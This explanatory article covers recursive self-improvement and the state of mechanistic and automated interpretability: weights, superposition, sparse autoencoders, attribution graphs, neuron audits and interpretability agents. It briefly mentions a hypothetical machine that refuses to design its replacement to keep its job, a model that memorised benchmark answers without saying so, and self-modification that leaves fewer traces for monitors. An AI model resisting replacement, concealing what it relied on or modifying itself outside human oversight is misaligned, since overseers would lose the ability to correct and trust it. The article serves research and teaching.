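# Automated interpretability and AI systems that rewrite their own weights

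## What would it take for a trained network to rewrite its own weights?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system uses its abilities to make itself or a successor more capable, then uses the added capability to do the same again. In the best-known version, a program reads its own source code, finds the weak spots and rewrites them. Today's leading AI systems don't fit this description because they are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program.

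Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks to explain what their parts compute. In automated interpretability, AI systems form, test or revise these explanations. If this work advanced far enough, an AI might be able to redesign weights on purpose. How much progress that would take depends on what a weight is and why weights are so hard to interpret.

### Weights, activations and training

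A small network might have one input x, one neuron and one output y. The neuron multiplies x by a number a and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its value is h = max(0, a × x). The network then multiplies h by a number c to get the output, y = c × h. The numbers a and c are the weights, which stay the same for every input. The number h is an activation, which the network computes afresh for each input and then discards.

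Suppose the network should triple any positive number and both weights start at 1. The input 2 then gives the output 2. The right answer is 6, so the squared error is 16. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Here the slope of the error is −16 for each weight, so with a step size of 0.01 both weights rise to 1.16. The output becomes about 2.69 and the error drops to about 10.9. After enough repetitions, both weights settle near 1.73, the square root of 3, and the network triples positive inputs.

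If a programmer had written the rule as y = 3 * x, anyone could make it quadruple x by replacing the 3 with a 4, and would know the result beforehand. The network has no 3 to replace, because the rule lies in the product of its two weights. If training starts from a = 1 and c = 2, it ends near 1.4 and 2.2, and that pair triples x just as well. A reader therefore can't infer the rule from the value 1.73 alone. A line of code also usually has an author, a purpose and names that hint at the purpose, while a weight has only a position and a value, and in a large language model it helps process many unrelated inputs.

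### Features and superposition

Neurons are often hard to interpret individually because each one doesn't correspond to a single thing the network keeps track of. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations rather than as a single neuron. A network can also store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then share neurons and interfere with one another.

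The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. The activations of two neurons can be plotted on a plane, and by symmetry the best arrangement spreads the three features evenly around it, 120 degrees apart. Feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 2 along (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network measures how far the current activations point in that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so activating one feature at full strength adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the others. If only one feature is active, the network can remove this interference by replacing negative readings with zero.

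| Active features | Raw readings for 1, 2, 3 | Readings after negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each reads at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel and the network detects none of them. Representing three features with two neurons is therefore a bad tradeoff if the features often occur together and a good one if they are rare. If each feature appears independently in one input out of twenty, two or more coincide in fewer than one input in a hundred.

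The same example shows the problem for an editor. Someone who wants to remove feature 1 might silence the first neuron because it responds most strongly to that feature. This removes feature 1, but features 2 and 3 now read 0.75 instead of 1. When both are active, they cancel to zero, because the silenced neuron was the one that distinguished that case from no features being active.

### Seed AI

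The idea of machines that improve machines dates back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

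Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and to need instruction much as a child does. He did not imagine a program studying its own code. The intelligence explosion he described comes mainly from machines designing new machines. But he also considered a story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it would lose its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

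The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later proposed the source-code version. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, credits him with the term and describes a seed AI as a general intelligence that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It could begin with little intelligence, but it must understand its own programming and be able to change that programming while keeping its original purpose.

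Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI asked to invent a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming problem, but if the AI uses X for its own memory, it can install the better algorithm in itself and face the next problem with a better memory. He compared the difference to that between simple and compound interest. A designer of constant ability m adds the same amount of improvement in each unit of time, so the total is y = m × t. If the designer is improving itself, the rate of improvement grows with what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m × y, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). He did not claim that real returns would follow this equation exactly, but he thought such a feedback loop would either die out or accelerate out of control, with few possibilities in between.

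His early writing was more cautious about the beginning of the process. He held that an explosion could not start from an unintelligent core, and that a young seed AI would have to work on small parts of itself, with clear measures of success that the programmers supplied. He also graded the understanding it would need:

- At the bottom, the AI can transform code only in ways that leave the algorithm as it was, like a compiler that makes a program run faster.
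- Next, it grasps what pieces of code are for, and can tell that two differently written routines do the same job.
- Above that, it can trace a line from a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to the algorithm responsible, and can therefore invent and test alternatives.
- At the top, it can connect an understanding of intelligence as a whole to particular lines of its own code.

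A network that could rewrite its own weights might still see diminishing returns. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist, surveyed the types of self-improving software and analysed the limits that computation puts on self-improvement.

### The opacity objection

A seed AI built as a neural network seems unable to take the first step. Training, rather than a designer, determines the inside of a network. It searches possible settings of the weights and keeps what lowers the error, so it favors clean modules only if they happen to lower the error too. In ordinary software, the memory algorithm and the memories are in separate files, so a programmer can replace the algorithm without thinking about the memories. But a network's knowledge and its way of thinking are in the same weights. A language model might well solve Yudkowsky's problem and invent a better memory algorithm, but it would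 have no separate memory component to replace.

Running on a set of weights also doesn't give a system knowledge of them. People see edges with their visual cortex without learning how edge detection works. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen, who writes on AI safety, argues that current AI systems likewise have no special insight into their own opaque workings. He says a model may be able to detect that its working memory is too small for a research task without understanding how to enlarge it.

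An editor who changes the weights would want to check that important properties, such as the system's goals, have survived, and this check may be about as complicated as the weights themselves. Without understanding how the weights work, an editor would ordinarily have to train a new network to get a better one, which costs a great deal of money and often takes months. Self-improvement that requires a training run at each step is far slower than a program editing itself in memory.

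A good reply to part of this is that deep learning does have source code: the files that specify the network's architecture, training procedure and data preparation. On this view, the weights are more like compiled output, and an AI that writes better training code is improving source code, as the classical argument requires. The reply defends the idea of recursive self-improvement in a broad sense, but not the idea of a seed AI, because the system still cannot read the weights of the successor it trains.

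A bolder reply is that AI systems might learn to predict the effects of weight changes, as they learned to predict how proteins fold, and could then build new reasoning circuits directly. Sceptics answer that choosing a useful change requires information that comes from running the network on data and measuring its errors, which is already most of the computation in gradient descent. This disagreement is about how much computation is needed, and it would remain even if the weights were perfectly readable.

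### The route through interpretability

The opacity objection depends on how little is currently understood about trained networks, which interpretability research aims to change. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (__RicG__, 2023), a pseudonymous forum essay mainly about the dangers, describes an AI that becomes good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms its own network carries out. It could then rewrite them as ordinary code, replace the corresponding parts of the network, and improve the code directly without expensive retraining. It could leave some parts as networks and still edit the rest. In a closely related approach, the AI would understand the weights well enough to edit them directly, without translating them into code. In both versions, interpretability provides the understanding that training did not, so the seed AI argument applies again.

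The argument depends mostly on assumptions that __RicG__ lists. Networks must be convertible into algorithms, and the algorithms must be easier to reason about than the weights. They must also run efficiently on available hardware, which __RicG__ calls perhaps the shakiest assumption, since graphics processors are already extremely good at the matrix multiplications that networks use. The assumption that the algorithms would be easier to reason about deserves as much doubt, because an exact description of a network could be correct and still be too long and tangled for any human or machine to improve.

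### Editing oneself and building a successor

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now covers much more than this. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the vocabulary from Good onward and found that most of the terms had a single use, while a handful, this one among them, became common property. According to METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), some writers apply it to any feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, and others only to feedback above a certain strength. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

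Lermen wants to keep the term "self-improvement" for what Yudkowsky meant by it in 2008, "rewriting your own source code in RAM". He contrasts this with automated AI research, in which AI systems curate data, tune settings and improve training tasks much as human researchers do. OpenAI's plans for automated researchers seem to him to be of this second kind. He expects such research to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback, because the systems do not understand what they are changing. He also thinks it could eventually lead to self-improvement in the narrow sense, for example if automated researchers discover architectures that are easier to interpret.

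A LessWrong post, *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, distinguishes two kinds of recursive self-improvement. In introspective self-improvement, the same entity does the thinking and improves it, and can observe and modify itself in ways outsiders can't. In extrospective self-improvement, different entities do the thinking and the improving, through hypotheses, code and experiments. According to the post, the extrospective kind should arrive gradually as AI systems take over more of the research, and should leave traces that people can monitor, because information has to pass between systems through external channels. The introspective kind might arrive more suddenly, and its gains might not transfer from one model to another.

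The boundary is not always clear. An AI could copy its own weights to a disk, study and edit the copy, and then run the edited version. By the post's definition this looks extrospective, since one instance works on another. Yet it takes the same understanding as editing the running system, and it produces the same network. A model can also improve an answer by thinking about its own reasoning, without changing any weights. We can call the model that changes weights the editor, and the network it changes the target. The two may or may not be copies of each other. Self-generated fine-tuning is different because the model only writes its own training examples, and gradient descent then sets the weights.

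### Five levels of legibility

"Understanding a network" can mean anything from a rough label on one neuron to a full engineering description. Legibility here means how well an editor understands a network for the purpose of acting on it. It has five levels, ordered for this reference rather than by a standard scale in the field. The network with three features and two neurons illustrates all five. Suppose the target no longer needs feature 1.

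1. Predict what a part does. The editor can say how a neuron or feature will respond to inputs it has not yet examined. The first neuron, for instance, will take the value 1 when feature 1 is active alone and −0.5 when either of the others is.
2. Locate the cause of a behaviour. The editor can point to the weights that produce the response to feature 1, and changing them confirms the claim. A single weight, the one that carries feature 1 into the first neuron, is enough.
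3. Change it without side effects. Silencing the whole neuron damaged features 2 and 3. Setting that one weight to zero removes feature 1 and leaves the response to the other two as it was.
4. Redesign it for the better. Two features now have a plane to themselves, so the 120-degree arrangement has lost its purpose. An editor who knows why it was there can move the remaining features to a right angle, and when both are active each will read 1 instead of 0.5.
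5. Verify that everything else is unchanged. With two features that are either on or off there are four cases, and the editor can check them all.

The levels are listed from easiest to hardest, but they do not strictly depend on one another. Gradient descent, for example, changes a network's behaviour without predicting what any part does. An editor may also reach the fourth level for one small part of a network and not even the first for the rest, so a claim about legibility should name the part it concerns.

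A seed AI needs to reach the last two levels for the parts that matter to its intelligence. The fifth level is where the small example most overstates an editor's ability. Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so a test of an edit covers only a sample and can miss faults outside it. Theorists have looked for a stronger guarantee in proofs about self-modifying agents, but for a trained network even the statement to be proved is hard to write down, because "everything else" includes abilities that no one has listed.

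## How much of a trained network can be read today?

To edit a network on purpose, people need to know what its parts are. Neurons are hard to interpret individually if a network stores its features in superposition, because each neuron then mixes several features. From 2023 onward, most researchers therefore looked for other units, using methods that extract them automatically from a trained network. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade the field that neurons were the wrong unit, argued that most neurons are readable after all.

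Almost all of this research is on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of activations for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes each token's activations separately.

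### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that translates activations into features. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place in it as a vector x. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations and has a fixed length of 1. The matching entry of f states how strongly that direction is present. Gradient descent sets A, b, D and d so as to minimise the loss

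L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Together they favour descriptions that are accurate and use few features. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate each feature most and labels the feature.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained such an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had only 512 neurons, and extracted many features that people could interpret. One feature responded to text about God, although no single neuron picked out such text.

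The penalty on active features distorts what the autoencoder finds in two ways. Suppose feature 1 from the two-neuron network is active alone at strength 1. Reporting it at strength f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2 the autoencoder reports 0.9, an underestimate. Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. Their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and describing them as two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A spare column of D that points along (0.5, 0.87) describes the same activations with a penalty of only λ. If the pair occurs often enough, training will favour the spare column, and the list of features will include a combination that the network never stored as a unit.

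Real autoencoders have shown similar problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that features looked vaguer on closer inspection. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

The reconstruction error matters too, because the missing part contains information the model uses. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Larger autoencoders do better. According to a LessWrong post, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability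 Paper*, Anthropic found that the error fell steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them, so each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last.

The most damaging results for sparse autoencoders came in 2025, from comparisons with linear probes. To build a probe, a researcher records a network's activations on examples with and without some concept, then finds the direction that best separates the two groups. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the two methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe did nearly perfectly, even on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. Probes restricted to autoencoder features did worse, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders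 Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran the comparison on over a hundred datasets, including under deliberately difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that autoencoders also lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

These tests suit probes, which need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. An autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for, which is probably the best reason to keep using one. Researchers have kept training them. Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability tools, lists autoencoders for recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

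### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A list of features describes what is present at one place in the network but leaves out how the network computed it. A transcoder addresses this by imitating an MLP. It receives the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output, again through a long list of mostly inactive features:

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here T(x) is the transcoder's output. If researchers put transcoders in place of the MLPs, they can follow a computation from feature to feature. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of all later layers as well as its own. These replacements are large. For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 36,864 neurons, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features, or sixteen per neuron. (Goodfire is an American startup that works on interpretability.)

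Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its answer to one particular prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its activations, including the attention pattern, which is how much each token drew on each earlier one.
2. Swap the transcoders in for the MLPs, keep the recorded attention pattern, and add a correction wherever a transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP it replaces. The replacement now gives exactly the original answer on this prompt.
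3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. With the attention pattern held constant this is simple arithmetic, an activation multiplied by the strength of a connection.
4. Discard the small contributions, group similar features, and read the remaining graph from the prompt to the answer.
5. Boost or suppress some of the features in the original model, and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

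TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude replied with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were active at the break between the lines, before Claude had written any of the second one. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of its line.

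That example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs showed only a small part of what the model was doing. Without the corrections from step 2, the replacement model's output matched the original's only about half the time. The corrections fix the output but have no labels, so the graph leaves the computation unexplained wherever they account for much of it. The graph also doesn't show why one token drew on another, because the procedure copies the attention pattern from the original model.

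A transcoder might also compute the MLP's output differently from the MLP itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and found that nearly half of the active features in late layers each tracked a single neuron. The other features differed from one training run to the next and did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, although many corresponded to concepts people could interpret. Much of what a transcoder correctly shows about a network's computation is therefore already present in the neurons.

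### Parameter decomposition

Autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, so changing the weights requires working backwards from those descriptions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an agenda by about thirty researchers from companies and universities, lists this among the main shortcomings of these methods, along with the size of their reconstruction errors. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead.

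*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces, W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …. Each piece detects one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For every input, a small auxiliary network estimates the importance gᵢ of each piece, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each piece by gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so a piece with g = 1 is unchanged and a piece with g = 0 shrinks by a random amount. The network's output should stay the same despite this shrinking. Training adjusts the pieces until they add up to W, the output is stable under the random shrinking, and as few pieces as possible count as important for any one input.

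In the network with three features and two neurons, the weights that carry features into neurons form a matrix with one column per feature: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A natural decomposition has three pieces, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 1 is active, the other two columns are multiplied by zero, so shrinking them doesn't change the output. The method can therefore separate the three pieces even though the features share neurons, and deleting the first piece removes feature 1 without affecting the other two features.

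Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms. Nobody has a list of a large language model's mechanisms to check the results against. The pieces the method finds would still need labels, and a piece that matters only for inputs missing from the sample would look unimportant.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

All three methods assume that individual neurons are a poor place to start. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

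Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He started with a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors had presented it as a textbook case of a neuron that mixes unrelated things, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to fox faces and pool tables but ignores a dobermann's muzzle and a snail's shell. The new label covers cases that "cats and cars" would get wrong, but it may still be too simple. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

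Cammarata explains neurons like this with what he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same thing but has no "iy" in it. Each step links two similar things, but the first and last can look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the steps between them. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

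Under superposition, the features that share a neuron need only be rare, not related. If that is what happens, the neuron has no unifying meaning, and a reader has to untangle it from its neighbours with something like an autoencoder. On Cammarata's account, the things that share a neuron are related, so a reader can study the neuron itself and look for the connection. An editor could also guess beforehand that silencing the "diy" neuron might damage the handling of "do it yourself".

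The evidence for superposition in trained models has always been indirect. A neuron that responds to two features shows only that the features don't line up with neurons. If feature 1 points along (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but the features are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Another survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), says nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to neurons responding to several features in a trained model.

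But readable neurons would not eliminate all superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and they all write to a shared list of only 1,600 activations per token. At most 1,600 directions in that list can be at right angles to one another. If most neurons have a meaning of their own, their outputs must overlap in the list, and later layers have to work despite the interference.

### What the audit counted

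Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and he estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. He also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and for this model he counts each direction separately, as a pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

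With 500 neurons in the sample, chance could move the 70% by only about four points either way, but the comparison with 2023 is less reliable. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and an automatic procedure scored the explanations. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, which means they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The 1.7% therefore presumably reflects a lower cut-off. Having "one main meaning" is a different test from either of these, and it allows for offshoots. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay an important advance but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Counting poles also favors the 90% figure, since a neuron whose two directions do unrelated jobs can count as two clean poles.

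Audits like this also depend on how easily people see patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2021 result in which researchers looked at the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a network and found coherent themes about as often as for real neurons. The 70% figure is therefore informative only to the extent that random directions would score lower under the same standard.

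### Does a partial reading help?

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and his team produced the negative results on autoencoders. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like they mix meanings.

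His larger worry is that explaining some of a neuron's behavior will not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless in every case anyone has examined and still contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Networks compute with combinations of neurons, which labels on single neurons do not describe. Even if 90% of neurons were readable and the exceptions were scattered at random, a computation that runs through 18 neurons would be fully readable only about 15% of the time.

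Cammarata answers that interpretability works like a crossword, in which each solved entry constrains the ones around it. The exceptions would then become easier to interpret as more of the network is understood, and reading a whole network might be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls this highly speculative. His claims should become easier to judge when Goodfire publishes the accompanying technical paper.

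In one of the essay's demonstrations, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Cammarata removed a group of 18 related neurons, the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24 and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability at 0.91. This demonstration led Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, to ask how much of such a group is necessary. Working with smaller models, he chose his own groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

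In his first experiment, Yavuz asked a small Qwen model about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons that affected its answers. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, hardly anything changed, because their activations were nearly constant from question to question. The answer depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained information about any particular city.

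The second experiment used two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle, which requires identifying Simba before reaching Scar. He set 12 neurons to the values they had taken on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Random neurons never had this effect. Fewer than 12 neurons were often enough, and sometimes a single one was. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate name, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each do so alone. The groups also worked on rephrasings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions.

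The weak effect on other questions is useful to an editor because it suggests that a change to such a group of neurons might stay fairly local. But if several separate sets of neurons can each change an answer, a successful intervention on one of them does not identify where the answer comes from.

### Current methods on the five levels

These methods do best at prediction, the first level of legibility. From the label on a feature or neuron, an editor can usually predict what will activate it strongly, but not everything else that will activate it. For the second level, finding the cause of a behaviour, attribution graphs and groups of neurons both work on individual prompts, and interventions can confirm the results. An editor needs more than a graph of one prompt, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt.

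Changing a behaviour without side effects is much harder. When Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, the model brought up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. This showed that the feature was labelled correctly, but also that the intervention was imprecise. Parameter decomposition fits the third level best because its pieces are weights that an editor could delete, but the clean separations Bushnaq and colleagues obtained were in small networks.

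None of these methods reaches the fourth level by itself. To redesign a part, an editor has to know why the current design helps the network and what would work better. An editor can't tell from the label "V shape" whether one neuron for pointed things serves InceptionV1 better than separate neurons for cats and cars would.

The fifth level requires a reading with no important gaps, and Nanda doubts anyone can guarantee one. Even on Cammarata's preliminary figures, Qwen3-32B has tens of thousands of poles that nobody understands. Transcoders do not solve this problem, because the replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so a safety check on it is weak evidence about the original.

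## Can AI systems do the work of interpretability?

Cammarata used AI tools to audit 500 neurons, but a large language model has more than a million. Nobody can study that many by hand, so automated interpretability uses language models to do the work. The first systems wrote labels for parts that researchers had already chosen. More recent ones are agents, in which a language model runs its own experiments in a loop and uses the results to decide what to do next. Both kinds can write explanations much faster than people can check them, so scoring explanations well is as important as writing them well.

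### The explain-predict-score loop

The system that OpenAI ran on GPT-2 XL in 2023 had three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads text that strongly activates a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), it saw five excerpts of 64 tokens each.
2. Predict. GPT-4 then gets the explanation without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
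3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to days of the week and half as strongly to months, and the test text is "On Tuesday we met in March".

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "days" | Prediction from "days and months" |
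|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| we | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The explanation "days, and months half as strongly" would lead to predictions of 10 and 5 and a perfect score of 1, since correlation ignores overall scale. But the explanation "days" also passes the 0.8 threshold that OpenAI used to pick out good explanations, even though it misses months completely.

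GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones. They scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's responses to them. OpenAI pointed out that the explanations describe only what activates a neuron, not its effects. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model begin the next sentence with a capital letter, or it might help keep a count of sentences.

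*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neuron was active on only 64% of the text that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered only half of the text that activated the neuron. Part of the problem is that OpenAI calculated each score from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake affects the score only when an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that five random excerpts include one is about 0.5%.

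Huang and colleagues also tested for causal effects. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and set a neuron that supposedly detects years to the value it had taken for a different year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match the different year. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had this role.

Later systems test explanations differently, but their tests have problems too. In one common test, a language model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The passages that activated a feature nearly always had the strongest activation on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked was right about 98% of the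 time, while the language models that read the explanations were right 84% of the time. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks, so the 98% figure is less certain.) OpenAI's data lists the excerpts with the strongest activations first, so Chen also tried simply predicting activity on the first five excerpts. This scored an average of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

A score means little without a baseline, such as the score for shuffled explanations. On fresh passages cut at random places, one scoring model reached 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the explanations contain some information.

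### Automated circuit discovery

Other systems look for whole circuits. Much circuit research studies prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The circuit behind this completion consists mostly of attention heads, the units in each layer that copy information between tokens. Each head has its own weights and copies its own kind of information.

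In 2023 a method called ACDC automated the search for circuits. It treats the network as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs send signals to later ones. It replaces the signal on each connection in turn with one from a different prompt and checks how much the output changes. If the change is small, it deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. Attribution patching speeds this up by estimating the effects from gradients, so it doesn't need a separate test for every connection.

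These methods find which parts matter, but people still have to work out what each part does. MAIA, an agent from 2024, automated some of that work for networks that process images. It generated and edited pictures to test its hypotheses about what a neuron detects, then revised the hypotheses based on the results.

### Agents that explain circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to build a similar agent to study language models. They chose six circuits that other researchers had published and told the agent which components belonged to each. For every component, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and repeated this until it settled on an explanation. It could inspect attention patterns or replace a component's output with that component's output on another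 prompt. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. It then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the published account completely. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and had it explain each component in a single attempt, without running more experiments.

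Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but across 150 ordinary passages the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would score lower for disagreeing with the published explanation.

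Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, it listed specific heads and their roles. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the circuit while analysing it, and most of its explanations used different words from the original paper. For another circuit, it could guess roughly the right algorithm.

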